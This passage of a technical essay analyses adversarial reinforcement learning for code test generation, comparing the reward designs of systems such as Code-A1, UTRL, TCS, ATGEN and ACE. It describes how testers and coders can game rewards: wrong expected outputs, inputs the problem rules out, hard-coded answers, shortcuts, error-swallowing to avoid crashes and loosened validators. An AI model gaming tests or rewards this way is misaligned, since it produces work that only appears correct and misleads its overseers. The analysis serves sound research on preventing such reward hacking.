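For code, the reference solution can serve as the antagonist. If $C^*$ is the reference and $C$ is the coder's program, the regret on a test $t$ is $\text{pass}(C^*, t) - \text{pass}(C, t)$. In the running example, with program A as the reference and two copies each of A and B from the coder, the four tests have average regrets of 0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0. Only the discriminating test t2 earns a positive reward. CURE derives its reward from an argument about ranking programs, but the values are the same regrets multiplied by the number of programs.

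Most systems use a simpler rule and count a failure only if the reference passes the test. This has the same effect as setting negative regret values to zero, so t3 earns 0 instead of −0.5. UTRL's discrimination reward works this way.

A reference solution has an advantage over PAIRED's antagonist because it doesn't need to learn. In PAIRED, the designer gets no reward for a solvable maze while it is too hard for the antagonist, but a correct reference solution passes every correct test from the start of training.

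Code also differs from mazes because any input that the problem permits has a right answer, whereas a maze itself can be unsolvable. A test becomes impossible only when the tester states the wrong answer.

The reference check can make rewards very rare at first, because the tester has to find a bug and get the output right in the same answer. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received almost no reward for long periods when trained on this reward from the start.

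TCS, the system in that paper, therefore begins by rewarding any test that the reference solution passes, except copies of the examples in the problem statement. Once about 75% of the tests are correct, it rewards only tests that the reference solution passes and a given wrong program fails. This switch came after 200 steps for the 1.5B model and 40 for a 7B model.

TCS uses one model in both roles and scores its programs only on the dataset's own tests, so the tester's mistakes don't affect the coder's scores. Training made the tester more useful for choosing between programs. Before training, the 1.5B model solved 5.6% of a set of competition problems per attempt, and choosing among 16 programs with its own tests raised this only to 5.8%. After training, the figures were 12.3% and 20.5%. These gains come from the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the benefit of starting with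 correctness.

### Why hard inputs get wrong outputs

Removing the reward for wrong outputs doesn't stop the tester from writing them. A bug tends to survive because the program handles the common cases, so the inputs that expose it are often unusual, and the right answer for an unusual input may be harder to find.

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function that should return the next palindrome after a given number. The faulty version is right for multiples of 10, so the input 120 (correct output 121) doesn't expose the bug, but 123 (correct output 131) does.

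Attack rate and output accuracy measure the two abilities separately. Attack rate is the share of tests whose input makes the faulty program return something different from the reference, whatever output the tester predicted. Output accuracy is the share of tests whose predicted output matches the reference's. A useful test needs both an input that exposes the fault and a correct predicted output.

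Their hardest benchmark has 170 faulty programs, each of which passes between 50% and 95% of the trusted tests. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests from the problem statement alone, its attack rate was 26.3% and its output accuracy was 57.3%. When it also saw the faulty program and was asked to break it, its attack rate rose to 39.8%, but its output accuracy fell to 40.8%. The share of tests that succeeded on both measures rose only slightly, from 13.5% to 14.7%.

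Prasad and colleagues conclude that outputs are hard to predict for inputs that break programs. That is plausible, but the second prompt also includes wrong code, which could mislead the model about the right answer. A cleaner comparison uses only the second prompt and compares how often the output was right for inputs that broke the program with how often it was right for inputs that didn't. Dividing the published rates gives the last two columns below.

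| Model | Attack rate | Output accuracy | Both | Output right, given a breaking input | Output right, given any other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1 8B | 40.6% | 26.9% | 9.6% | 24% | 29% |
| Llama3 8B | 38.0% | 37.1% | 11.5% | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 40.8% | 14.7% | 37% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 52.0% | 48.4% | 29.4% | 57% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3% | 58.0% | 33.3% | 61% | 54% |
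| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 60.4% | 33.3% | 61% | 59% |

The three small models do worse on breaking inputs, as the explanation predicts, but the three larger ones do as well or better. With this many programs, gaps of a few points could be chance, but the 17-point gap for Qwen2.5 32B probably isn't. Perhaps a model that has actually located a bug has also worked out what the program should have done, while a weak model finds breaking inputs partly by luck. If so, the trade-off has more to do with small testers than with testing in general, though most of the testers in the training experiments described so far are small.

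UTGen, the training method in the same paper, uses no reward. A language model puts bugs into correct programs and proposes inputs. The method keeps the inputs on which the buggy and original programs give different outputs, and takes the expected outputs from the original. The model then writes reasoning that leads to each output and trains on these examples. For Qwen2.5 7B, this gave an attack rate of 42.0% and an output accuracy of 58.0%, with 20.2% of tests having both a breaking input and a correct output. So even after training, more than half of the breaking inputs came with a wrong output.

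Prasad and colleagues reduce the remaining errors by having the model predict each output eight times and keeping the most common answer only if it gets at least half the votes. They tested this in a repair task, where a model had three rounds to fix faulty programs using the generated tests. With UTGen's tests, it fixed 37.5% of the programs with the vote and 26.2% without it. For tests written from the problem statement alone, the drop was much smaller, from 34.8% to 30.8%. Tests aimed at bugs evidently depend more on the vote to get the output right.

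*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (2026) deals with the same gap under the name "oracle conversion" (in software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the right output). It measures how useful an input could be separately from whether the model's predicted output turns that input into a working test.

In adversarial training, a badly designed reward can reinforce these mistakes. If the tester is rewarded whenever the code fails a test, even when the expected output is wrong, a mistake on a hard input earns the same reward as finding a real bug. The tester soon learns to write wrong expected outputs for easy inputs too.

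### Three rewards and one plateau

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, show how different rewards affect the trade-off. Their tester receives a problem and a faulty program and writes one test. The standard reward adds three equally weighted parts, one for a correct expected output, one for making the program fail, and one for the answer's format. The part for making the program fail counts only if the expected output is correct.

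Before adding any adversarial training, they compared this kind of combined reward with two alternatives. One rewarded a correct output and a program-breaking input separately, so the tester could get the second reward even when its output was wrong. The other rewarded only a usable attack, meaning a breaking input with the correct output. The last column is again calculated by dividing the published figures.

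| Reward | Correct outputs | Breaking inputs | Usable attacks | Output right, given a breaking input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output and input paid separately | 44.67% | 62.56% | 30.07% | 48% |
| Usable attacks only | 67.72% | 47.53% | 29.74% | 63% |
| All parts combined | 65.64% | 47.09% | 30.29% | 64% |

The share of usable attacks is about 30% in every row. Li and colleagues take this to mean that changing the reward shifts the model's focus without making it better at the whole task. That's a fair reading for a tester that has to work alone, but a training system with a reference solution can fill in the outputs itself. The first tester clearly produces the best inputs of the three, with nearly 63% of them exposing a bug.

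Rewarding only usable attacks seems to have worked from the start here, although the similar reward in TCS was too sparse for a small model. One difference is that the 3B and 7B models Li and colleagues used already produced usable attacks about 7% and 14% of the time before training, so many groups would have contained at least one success to reinforce.

They added an adversarial loop to get past the plateau. The code generator, GPT-4o-mini, doesn't learn during this loop. It writes ordinary solutions to a problem, and the system looks for one that passes the tester's current test but fails the trusted tests. That program becomes the tester's next target. The adaptive version runs this search only when the tester has already beaten the old target, while the unconditional version runs it every time.

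| Tester | Correct outputs | Usable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, no adversarial loop | 66.95% | 29.96% |
| 3B, unconditional | 68.93% | 32.38% |
| 3B, adaptive | 70.36% | 30.95% |
| 7B, no adversarial loop | 71.56% | 34.02% |
| 7B, unconditional | 74.97% | 34.57% |
| 7B, adaptive | 74.42% | 36.99% |

The share of usable attacks rose by 0.6 to 3 percentage points. With 911 test cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the smaller gains could easily be noise. The paper reports both 36.99% and 36.22% for the adaptive 7B tester, which suggests that repeated runs vary a little. Reinforcement learning without the loop had already raised the 7B model from 14% to 34%, so most of its improvement came from that training.

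More adversarial pressure also brought the trade-off back. When Li and colleagues raised the search limit from 10 attempts to 30, the share of breaking inputs rose from 48.0% to 49.9%, but correct outputs fell from 74.1% to 70.7%. Asking GPT-4o-mini to plant subtle bugs didn't help either. In the adaptive version, this produced the highest output accuracy, 76.3%, but only 32.7% usable attacks. The tester probably had trouble learning from these artificial bugs and shifted toward the reward it could get more reliably.

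The same paper has some evidence of how inaccurate tests affect a coder's training. When an untrained Qwen2.5 7B supplied the tests, the coder's reward levelled off at about 0.7. The reward is the average of two formatting scores, which had quickly reached 1, and the share of tests passed, so that share must have been around 0.1. Li and colleagues say the tests weren't good enough to give a useful signal. Wrong outputs probably explain much of this. In the main experiment, only about 27% of that model's tests had the right output. If the same held here, even a perfect coder would have passed only about a quarter of them.

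### Paying for validity and failure separately

Code-A1 rewards its tester for valid tests and for failures by the coder's program, but doesn't require the same test to earn both rewards. Wang and colleagues first run each test's function call on the reference solution and discard calls that crash or repeat an earlier one. If a call runs but the tester predicted the wrong output, the test loses its credit for validity, but they keep the input and replace the output with the reference solution's. They then run the coder's program on the corrected tests.

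With $\text{Valid}$ as the share of the tester's original tests that were valid and $\text{Pass}$ as the share of corrected tests that the program passes, the reward is

$$R_T = \alpha\,\text{Valid} + (1-\alpha)\,(1 - \text{Pass})$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Take suites of five tests written against program B, where the hard inputs are lists of negative numbers:

| Suite | Valid | 1 − Pass | Reward |
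|---|---|---|---|
| Easy inputs, wrong outputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy inputs, correct outputs | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hard inputs, wrong outputs | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hard inputs, correct outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A suite of tests like t4 now gets no reward, because the replacement turns "[1, 2] gives 7" into a test that B passes. But a suite of trivial tests gets the same reward as a suite of hard inputs with wrong expected outputs. The best suite gets twice as much as either, so a tester that can write it has an incentive to do so.

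A weaker tester may earn more reward from easy tests than from hard ones. Suppose that when it aims for hard inputs, it matches the rates Prasad and colleagues found for Qwen2.5 7B, with 40% of inputs breaking the program and 41% of outputs correct. Its expected reward is then about 0.40, while easy tests with 99% correct outputs earn about 0.50. If reward came only from tests that are both correct and failed by the program, as in TCS, easy tests would earn 0 and hard ones about 0.15. Adding the two parts of the reward gives the tester something to learn from at the start, but it also rewards trivial tests.

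Once Code-A1 has stored tests that earlier programs failed, the failure part becomes $\frac{1}{2}(\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}} - \text{Pass} + 1)$, where $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ is the program's pass rate on the stored tests. All the suites in a group face the same program, so $\text{Pass}_{\text{hist}}$ is the same for all of them and GRPO subtracts it out. The rest of the failure part counts half as much as before. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the suite of hard inputs with wrong outputs now earns 0.25 less than the trivial suite.

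Wang and colleagues tried other values of $\alpha$ with their 1.5B models, scoring testers by Mul, the product of test accuracy and mutation score. With $\alpha = 0$, where only failures count, Mul was 3.94, compared with 7.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3.63 before any training. The tester's entropy also spiked, meaning its outputs became much more random, and Wang and colleagues attribute its hard tests to chance. With $\alpha = 1$, the validity-only run in which the tester settled on trivial tests, the coder's reward rose but the coder had little to learn from. A mixture also worked better in UTRL's experiments with different weights.

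The run with $\alpha = 0$ doesn't quite test the impossible-assertion problem, because the reference was still correcting the outputs and t4 would have earned nothing. UTRL, TCS and ATGen also use the reference to block that strategy. So the direct evidence that an unguarded adversary ruins training still comes from work on mazes and robots. For code there is only the arithmetic, which is simple enough that the lack of direct evidence probably doesn't matter much.

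### Discarding a test or correcting it

A training system that finds a test with a wrong expected output can discard it, as UTRL does, or correct it, as Code-A1 does. Suppose the tester writes t1 and also claims that [-5, -2] gives −5. Discarding the second test leaves only t1, which programs A and B both pass. Correcting it produces t2, and the coder learns to avoid B's bug.

Correcting a test's wrong output is therefore better for the coder than discarding the test, especially when a weak tester makes most of its mistakes on inputs that break the code. In ATGen's experiment with separate rewards, discarding every test with a wrong output would leave 30% of the tests as usable attacks, while correcting the outputs would leave nearly 63%.

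Correcting a test's expected output can weaken the tester's incentive to get it right. If the corrected test still earns the failure reward, the tester loses only the validity part of its reward when its answer is wrong. A system could score the coder on corrected tests but reward the tester only for tests whose outputs were right without correction. None of the systems described so far does this.

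If the reference can supply every output, the tester could also stop predicting them. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had the tester write only function calls. The coder's average score over three benchmarks fell from 56.95 to 56.59, though its score on one of them rose. The tester's accuracy with five tests fell much more, from 27.05% to 11.18%, which is below the untrained model's 16.29%, and its Mul fell to 2.43.

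They conclude that predicting outputs prevents impossible tests and preserves the tester's ability to write complete ones. Only the second claim seems right, because when the reference supplies the output, at least one program passes every test. The low accuracy is unsurprising, since the evaluation required the tester to predict outputs, which it had stopped practising. Someone who only wants a better coder could probably drop the predictions with little loss, but they are necessary if the tester will later be used on problems without a reference solution.

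### A faulty reference and several right answers

These remedies all assume that the reference is correct. Suppose the reference is the buggy program B. Test t2 correctly gives −2 as the expected output for [-5, -2], but B returns 0. A system that discards tests with wrong outputs would lose t2, its best test. Correcting the outputs is better than discarding the tests when the reference is sound, but here it does more harm, because it changes t2's expected output to 0, so that correct programs fail the test and buggy ones pass.

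The tester can also earn reward for demanding a wrong output. If its test expects 0 for [-5, -2], the test matches the reference and program A fails it, so the test earns full reward. This problem gets worse as the coder improves. If every input has one right answer, a correct program can disagree with the reference only where the reference is wrong. Once the coder writes mostly correct programs, almost all the remaining failures come from the reference's bugs, so the tester is rewarded for targeting them. The coder can then raise its own reward by copying the bugs, after which neither model gains by changing its behavior.

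It is unclear how often this happens, because neither TCS nor Prasad and colleagues measure how many of their reference solutions are wrong. TCS kept only 6,318 of the 25,433 problems in its source dataset, requiring adequate test coverage and at least one solution that passes every test. This filter helps, but a solution can pass every test and still have bugs. Prasad and colleagues consider their references very likely correct because people or leading models wrote them, and they check only that the code runs.

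A correct reference can also lead to tests that reject correct programs when a problem has more than one right answer. Code-A1's problem about triples that add up to a target doesn't specify an order, but the tests compare lists with Python's `==`, which requires the same items in the same order. For [-1, 0, 1, 2, -1, -4] and a target of 0, the expected output is [[-1, -1, 2], [-1, 0, 1]]. A program that returns the same two triples in the opposite order fails, even though it is correct.

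The human-written tests for this problem use the same comparison, so the flaw didn't start with the tester. But training can make it matter more, because a white-box tester can detect when a program doesn't sort its results, and it earns both parts of the reward for an input where the order differs. One of the trained tester's inputs, [-2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 2], has two valid triples, and its expected output lists them in the reference's order. On that test, a correct program that lists them in a different order scores no better than one that returns duplicates.

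Prasad and colleagues define a valid test more strictly, as one whose expected output is what every correct program returns. If outputs are compared exactly, no expected output would be valid for these inputs under that definition, because correct programs return different outputs. Running a single reference program can't detect this. CURE requires every correct program in the group to pass a test, which could detect the problem in principle, but only if the trusted tests that identify the correct programs accept either order.

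The test for this problem is easy to fix by sorting the numbers in each triple, and then the triples, in both the expected and actual outputs before comparing them. Other problems need a custom checker that decides whether an answer is acceptable, for instance when any shortest route through a graph is correct. Code-A1's format allows only a call and one fixed answer, so it excludes tests that check properties of the output, which Wang and colleagues list as a limitation of the system.

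## Tests that use inputs the problem rules out

A reference solution can be correct on every input the problem allows and still produce bad tests. Its behavior on inputs the problem rules out depends on how it happened to be written, but an out-of-constraint test treats that behavior as the correct answer.

These inputs take several forms:

- Some are empty or malformed, like the empty list in t3 or a list with a word among the numbers.
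- Some are out of range. The largest-number problem allows up to 100 integers, so a list of 101 breaks the rules.
- Some break a promise that the program relies on. Binary search finds an item quickly by assuming that the list is in order, and it can miss the item if the list isn't.
- Some are so large that a correct program runs out of time. Comparing every pair takes about half a million steps for 1,000 items and half a trillion for a million.

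Inputs that a problem rules out can be very similar to good tests. If a problem allows at most 100 numbers, a list of exactly 100 is a useful edge case, but a list of 101 is an unfair test. The usual prompts push test generators towards that boundary. UTRL prompts for inputs that expose "extreme or subtle edge cases", and Code-A1 prompts for boundary values and rare branches.

Models do generate inputs that the problem rules out. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024), which asked models for basic, edge and large-scale tests, attributes many of the resulting runtime errors to such inputs. However, counting runtime errors misses invalid inputs that don't cause a crash, which are the ones that can get past a reference solution.

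### How a bad input passes the reference check

Test t3 favours the buggy program B, and t2 favours the correct program A. In a suite of only such tests, the update moves the coder towards whichever program more tests favour, so two tests like t3 and one like t2 are enough to train it towards B's bug.

Running the reference removes t3 if the reference is `max(xs)`, which crashes on the empty list. But suppose the problem also limits the numbers to between −10⁹ and 10⁹, and the reference looks like this:

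```
def largest(xs):
    best = -10**9
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

This program is correct for every permitted list. For the empty list it returns its placeholder, −10⁹, so a test that expects −10⁹ for `[]` counts as valid. A crashes on that test and B returns 0. If the coder has written two copies of A and two of B, all four programs fail, and the test on its own earns a UTRL discrimination reward of 1, compared with 0.5 for t2. A program that starts from the same placeholder but skips the last number passes the test, so it gets more reward from it than A does.

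A tester that can't see the reference has to guess the placeholder, which should limit the damage in UTRL. Common placeholders like 0 and −1 are easy to guess, but −10⁹ is harder. In Code-A1, the tester doesn't need to guess correctly, because the system replaces a wrong guess with the placeholder and the tester still gets credit for the failure.

Code-A1's rule against repeated calls doesn't help much either. If the reference is `max(xs, default=0)`, the tester can fill its five slots with `[]`, `()`, `""`, `{}` and `set()`. The calls are all different, and the reference returns 0 for each without an error. Program A crashes on all five, and B passes all five. If the tester predicts the zeros and the system hasn't yet stored any earlier failures, this suite earns the full reward of 1 against A. No suite of permitted inputs can earn more than 0.5 against A, because A passes them all.

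As with a faulty reference, the tester's incentive to use inputs the problem rules out grows as the coder improves and permitted inputs stop producing failures. The coder can learn what references usually return for empty input, which does little harm if they all follow one convention. If some return 0 and others −10⁹, the coder will keep failing some of these tests however good its code is, and the tester will keep earning reward for them.

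Code-A1's store of past failures could make this worse. Wang and colleagues keep a count for each stored test, which rises when a program fails the test and falls when one passes. They remove the test when its count reaches zero. Once a problem has stored tests, those tests determine half of the coder's reward on it. A test that correct programs always fail would never be removed. One sample entry in the paper, with a count of 10, expects `False` from a function that decides whether a string can form a palindrome, given the arguments "aaa" and 1. The entry appears without its problem statement, and its high count could mean that the test is either hard or unfair.

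### What the published systems check

Code-A1, UTRL and ATGEN all validate tests by running the reference. In UTRL, Lee and colleagues also apply a 10-second time limit to both the reference and the coder's programs. In ATGEN, Li and colleagues count a crash of the attacked program as a successful attack.

As described, none of these procedures checks the input against the constraints in the problem statement. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* acknowledges that its rewards don't enforce the constraints, although its proof that generated tests can reliably pick out a correct program assumes that every generated input satisfies them.

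This problem is inferred from the papers' descriptions of their methods rather than measured. The systems' code may contain checks that the papers leave out, and the main results don't include the share of generated inputs that break the rules. Some evidence also suggests that the damage was limited. UTRL's coder solved 15.3% of held-out competition problems after training against generated tests, compared with 15.9% after training on trusted tests. If unfair tests had dominated its reward, the gap would probably have been much larger.

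The coder's reward also affects which model a bad input can affect. TCS and CURE score the coder on trusted tests, so a bad input can distort only the tester's training, and CURE's reward already penalises t3 when the group contains both A and B. In UTRL and Code-A1, a bad input that gets past the reference affects the coder's training.

Researchers could measure the problem fairly easily by saving the tester's inputs throughout training and checking them afterwards with carefully written validators. If the share of invalid inputs rose mainly on problems where the reference solution returns a value for them rather than crashing, the reward would be the likely cause.

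### Searching for crashes

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) tests programs without expected outputs. For each problem, a single language model writes 16 programs and 16 test inputs, using one set of small trainable add-ons to its weights for the programs and another for the inputs. Each program runs on each input, and a run succeeds if the program finishes normally within the time and memory limits, whatever it prints.

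An input counts as desirable if some of the programs fail on it and others succeed, and as undesirable if none fails. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from examples labelled good or bad, then makes desirable inputs more likely.

If the tester doesn't supply expected outputs, it can't write tests with wrong ones. But forbidden inputs can easily crash a program, and the desirable and undesirable labels can be reversed. In the running example, `[]` is labeled desirable because A crashes and B doesn't, while `[-5, -2]` is labeled undesirable because B prints the wrong answer without crashing.

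Huang and colleagues try to keep the inputs within the rules. In their prompt, they tell the tester to follow the problem's input format, though they also suggest empty input as an edge case. They say they discard tests that violate the input specifications, but not how they detect them. They also discard any input on which all the programs fail, since it may well be invalid. (The printed algorithm instead labels such inputs undesirable, which would discourage the tester from producing them.) It isn't clear that any of this stops `[]`, on which only some of the programs fail.

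Trusted tests do much of the work of protecting the coder. To become a training example, a program has to pass at least 80% of the trusted tests and finish normally on at least 30% of the tester's inputs. The system then ranks the remaining programs by

$$s = 0.6\,r_{\text{trusted}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{adv}}$$

where $r_{\text{trusted}}$ is the share of trusted tests passed and $r_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of the tester's inputs on which the program finishes normally. At most one program in eight becomes a training example.

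The ranking can still go wrong. Suppose a fifth of the trusted tests use all-negative lists. B fails those tests but never crashes, so it scores $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.88$. A passes every trusted test and scores $1 - 0.4x$, where $x$ is the share of the tester's inputs that crash it. If $x$ is above 0.3, B ranks above A.

In practice, the coders improved. The table gives the percentage of problems solved per attempt, with CURE's published models of similar size for comparison:

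| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 25.6 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| CURE, 4B | 33.3 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| ACE, 4B | 35.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| CURE, 7B | 29.5 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| ACE, 7B | 28.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

ACE beats CURE in five of the six comparisons and improves on the untrained model in all six. It's less clear how much of these gains comes from the crash tests. Replacing the trained tester with one that produces random variations lowered the 4B model's score on CodeContests from 34.8% to 30.7%. But in the main results, the full system scores 46.7% on the same benchmark and even the untrained model scores 41.7%, so the two sets of figures don't seem comparable. The paper also doesn't include a run that selects programs by trusted tests alone.

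Huang and colleagues also used automatic rules to classify a sample of the final inputs. About 30% were boundary or extreme cases, a category that includes empty inputs, and 24% had unusual formatting, such as irregular spacing. Their definition of unusual formatting requires a valid layout, but they don't report a separate check for this. A program written to read exactly the format the problem specifies could easily crash on some of these inputs.

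Crash tests can find real bugs. In the paper's example, a program wrongly assumes that every cycle in a graph has a tree node leading into it, and crashes when a cycle has none. But a coder can avoid crashes without fixing anything, by catching every error and printing a default answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to future work.

### Checking the input first

The most direct remedy is an input validator. For the largest-number problem it takes only a few lines:

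```
def valid_input(xs):
    return (type(xs) is list
            and 1 <= len(xs) <= 100
            and all(type(x) is int and abs(x) <= 10**9
                    for x in xs))
```

The training system runs the validator on each input before it runs the reference. If the validator returns `False`, the test earns no reward and never reaches the coder. The order matters in a system that corrects outputs, like Code-A1, because otherwise the reference would fill in an answer for an input that has no right answer.

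Some constraints are harder to check. One of UTRL's sample problems allows several square matrices with up to 1,000 rows each, but also limits their combined rows to 1,000. A validator that checked each matrix separately would accept two matrices of 600 rows, even though together they exceed the combined limit. If a problem guarantees that exactly one answer exists, the validator may have to do much of the work of solving the problem to check this.

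The same conditions can also go into the reference as preconditions, which stop the program when an input breaks them. EvalPlus, the 2023 project behind the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks, added assertions of this kind to benchmark problems. Here, one line at the top of the reference would be enough to deal with t3:

```
assert 1 <= len(xs) <= 100
```

With the assertion, the reference fails on `[]` whatever placeholder it uses, so the existing checks in UTRL and Code-A1 would discard the test. This may be the easiest fix for systems that already run a reference. The coder's programs don't need the assertion because the bad input never reaches them.

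Human programming contests have long used validators. On the contest site Codeforces, participants can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input on which they expect it to fail. The problem author's validator checks the input against the constraints, and the author's solution supplies the answer, so the attacker gains nothing by breaking the rules or inventing an output. An adversarial training system could work the same way, but Code-A1's experiments showed that a tester that never predicts outputs gets worse at writing complete tests.

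### Generator programs and several references

A system can make invalid inputs less likely instead of filtering them out later. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write programs that generate inputs, because models have trouble writing large valid inputs directly. One kind of generator draws random values that respect the stated types and ranges. Another produces inputs for each class of output, such as "yes" and "no". A third produces inputs meant to make flawed or slow algorithms fail. The model also writes some small inputs directly.

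Their example is a row of squares with different heights, where the task is to find the longest run of steps to the right without going up. A slow program starts from every square and moves right as far as it can. It passes the model's handwritten tests, which have at most 20 squares, and the random tests. The adversarial generator produces 100,000 squares in strictly descending order, and the program runs out of time. This failure is fair because the problem allows up to 100,000 squares, but a failure on ten million might not be.

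A generator can also implement the constraints incorrectly, and then it may produce thousands of invalid inputs. But its limits are set in a few lines of code, which are much easier to check than the inputs.

For the outputs, He and colleagues run all the human-written solutions available for a problem and keep an output only if at least 90% of them agree. This also catches some bad inputs. Here is what three correct references for the largest-number problem return:

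| Reference | [] | [-5, -2] | A million numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` | crash | −2 | the largest |
| `max(xs, default=0)` | 0 | −2 | the largest |
| Loop starting at −10⁹ | −10⁹ | −2 | the largest |

The references give different outputs for the empty list, so the system drops it. They give the same output for the list of a million numbers, so the system keeps it, even though the problem allows only 100 numbers and a correct program that compares every pair would time out. The system therefore needs a size check too. Requiring the references to agree can also remove good tests. If two out of ten references share B's bug, only 80% give the same output for [-5, -2], and the system drops the best test in the example.

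The whole procedure yields valid tests for 81.9% of problems. He and colleagues measure precision (the share of programs passing the tests that are actually correct) and recall (the share of correct programs that pass). Precision was on average 11.2 points higher than with the baselines, and recall was 11.0 points higher. Recall is more relevant here because tests with forbidden inputs make correct programs fail. But tests with wrong expected outputs also lower recall, so the improvement doesn't show how many forbidden inputs the generators avoided.

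The tests also helped in training. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, once with the tests from TACO, a set of competition problems, and once with their own. Before this training, the model solved 38.5% of LiveCodeBench problems per attempt. TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, while the new tests raised it to 39.4%. The chance of solving a problem within ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the new ones. These tests come from a fixed collection, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work against a tester rewarded for finding loopholes.

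CodeContests+, another collection of competition problems, addresses that weakness more directly by combining generators with validators, and Lee and colleagues cite it as an example of this approach. The combination also makes sense for adversarial training, because the validator can reject invalid inputs when the generator gets a limit wrong.

### Should correct code survive bad input?

t3 is not a good test because the three references above each do something different with an empty list, and the problem gives no reason to prefer any of them. Training on t3 would teach the coder to guess what one particular reference does. A working programmer might still want A to handle an empty list, since real users often send bad input. That is a good reason to ask for robust code, but it doesn't justify using t3.

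If robustness matters, the problem statement should specify the behavior for inputs it would otherwise rule out. Adding "return None for an empty list" makes `[]` a permitted input, so a test that checks for `None` becomes valid. The reference and the validator then have to change too.

ACE's standard is easier to defend because the program only has to finish normally, whatever answer it returns. But crashing can be better. Python's `max` deliberately raises an error for an empty list. Program B returns 0, which looks like a real answer, so the caller may not notice that anything went wrong.

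In other cases, it isn't clear what the problem rules out. Code-A1's problem about triples of numbers specifies an array of integers as input but gives no minimum length. Its human-written tests include an empty array and expect an empty list of triples, which seems reasonable because an array with no numbers has no triples. A validator that required at least three numbers would reject this trusted test. When the problem statement doesn't make clear whether an input is allowed, the best available rule is probably to accept it if several independently written references agree on the answer.

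### Who writes the validator

Contest authors often write validators for their own problems, but most training problems don't come with one. A language model could write them from the problem statements. The tester shouldn't write them during training, because a loose validator can increase its reward. With `max(xs, default=0)` as the reference and A as the program, a correct validator limits the tester's reward in Code-A1 to 0.5. A validator that always returns `True` accepts the five empty inputs from earlier, which raises the reward to 1. Training would therefore favour the loose validator, and invalid inputs would no longer be rejected.

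The coder has the opposite incentive. If it wrote a validator for B that accepted only positive numbers, no test could expose B's bug, and the coder would get full reward for wrong code.

A separate model can make the same mistake without any incentive, perhaps by misreading "integers" as "positive integers". An overly strict validator may be harder to notice than a loose one, because it removes good tests and the coder's reward goes up. A loose validator lets through tests that correct programs fail, which someone may investigate.

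Trusted tests offer a simple way to check whether a validator is too strict, since it should accept all their inputs. The TACO evaluation problems that Lee and colleagues use have about 202 trusted tests each, which would expose many such mistakes. The check is much weaker for a problem with only three to five trusted tests. To check whether the validator is too loose, someone has to confirm that it rejects inputs that deliberately break the constraints, such as an empty list, a list with one item too many or a sorted list put out of order. Both checks should happen before training starts, and the validator should then stay fixed. If it needs correcting later, neither model should receive reward for the correction.

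## Programs that pass the tester's tests and are still wrong

Even if every test the tester writes has a permitted input and the correct expected output, a program can pass them all and still be wrong, because the tests cover only some of the inputs. If training makes such programs more common, the coder is overfitting to the tester. Its pass rate rises on generated tests but not on trusted tests. This can happen even with tests that used to catch many bugs, because the coder changes during training until those tests no longer catch its bugs.

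### Hard-coded answers, shortcuts and missed bugs

The crudest way to pass without solving the problem is to hard-code answers. For the largest-number problem, a program could check whether the list is [-5, -2] and, if so, return -2.

A shortcut is a more general rule that works on the kind of input the tester usually writes. For example, the prompt that Li and colleagues used to have GPT-4o-mini plant bugs includes a faulty program for adding two integers. It prints the right sum if the first number is below 5 and prints 0 otherwise. Tests that use only numbers below 5 would not expose the bug.

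A missed bug is an ordinary mistake on inputs that the tester doesn't try. Program B has one if the tester never tests a list of negative numbers. The reward didn't cause this bug, but it doesn't penalize the coder for it either.

*TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, distinguishes hard-coded outputs from special treatment of the tests' inputs, and recommends running the program on a slightly changed version of a special-cased input. A program with a stored answer for [-5, -2] will probably fail on [-6, -2]. But B also fails on [-6, -2], so someone still has to read the code to tell a trick from an honest mistake.

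Hard-coding is difficult in adversarial training because the coder writes its program before the tests exist. In Code-A1, the coder writes eight programs per problem on each of three passes through the training problems, so it has only 24 attempts to learn the answers to any one problem's tests, which also keep changing. Shortcuts and missed bugs seem more likely than hard-coding, since the same flaw can earn reward on many problems.

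### Eight tests with the same target

The tests for Code-A1's problem about triples that add up to a target leave room for a shortcut. Wang and colleagues print eight that their tester wrote after training. All eight use a target of 0, and in all eight at least one triple exists. The following program passes every one of them:

```
from itertools import combinations

def threeSum(nums, target):
    triples = {tuple(sorted(c)) for c in combinations(nums, 3)
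               if sum(c) == 0}
    return [list(t) for t in sorted(triples)]
```

It never uses `target`. To be correct, it would have to compare the sum with `target` instead of 0.

A program that stops after finding one triple is wrong but could also earn full reward. Code-A1's prompt calls for eight tests, but only five count, apparently the first five, and each of those has exactly one triple in its answer.

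The human-written tests for the problem also use targets of 1, 8 and 10, but only the test with target 1 catches the program above, which passes the other seven of the eight tests. With targets 8 and 10, the correct answer is an empty list, and the program returns an empty list too because no three of the numbers in those tests add up to 0.

The tester already had this habit before training. All eight tests printed from that stage use a target of 0, and so does the example in the problem statement. The best-known version of the problem has no target and asks for triples that add up to zero. Both models have probably seen that version many times, which makes the coder more likely to write the bug that the tester doesn't check for.

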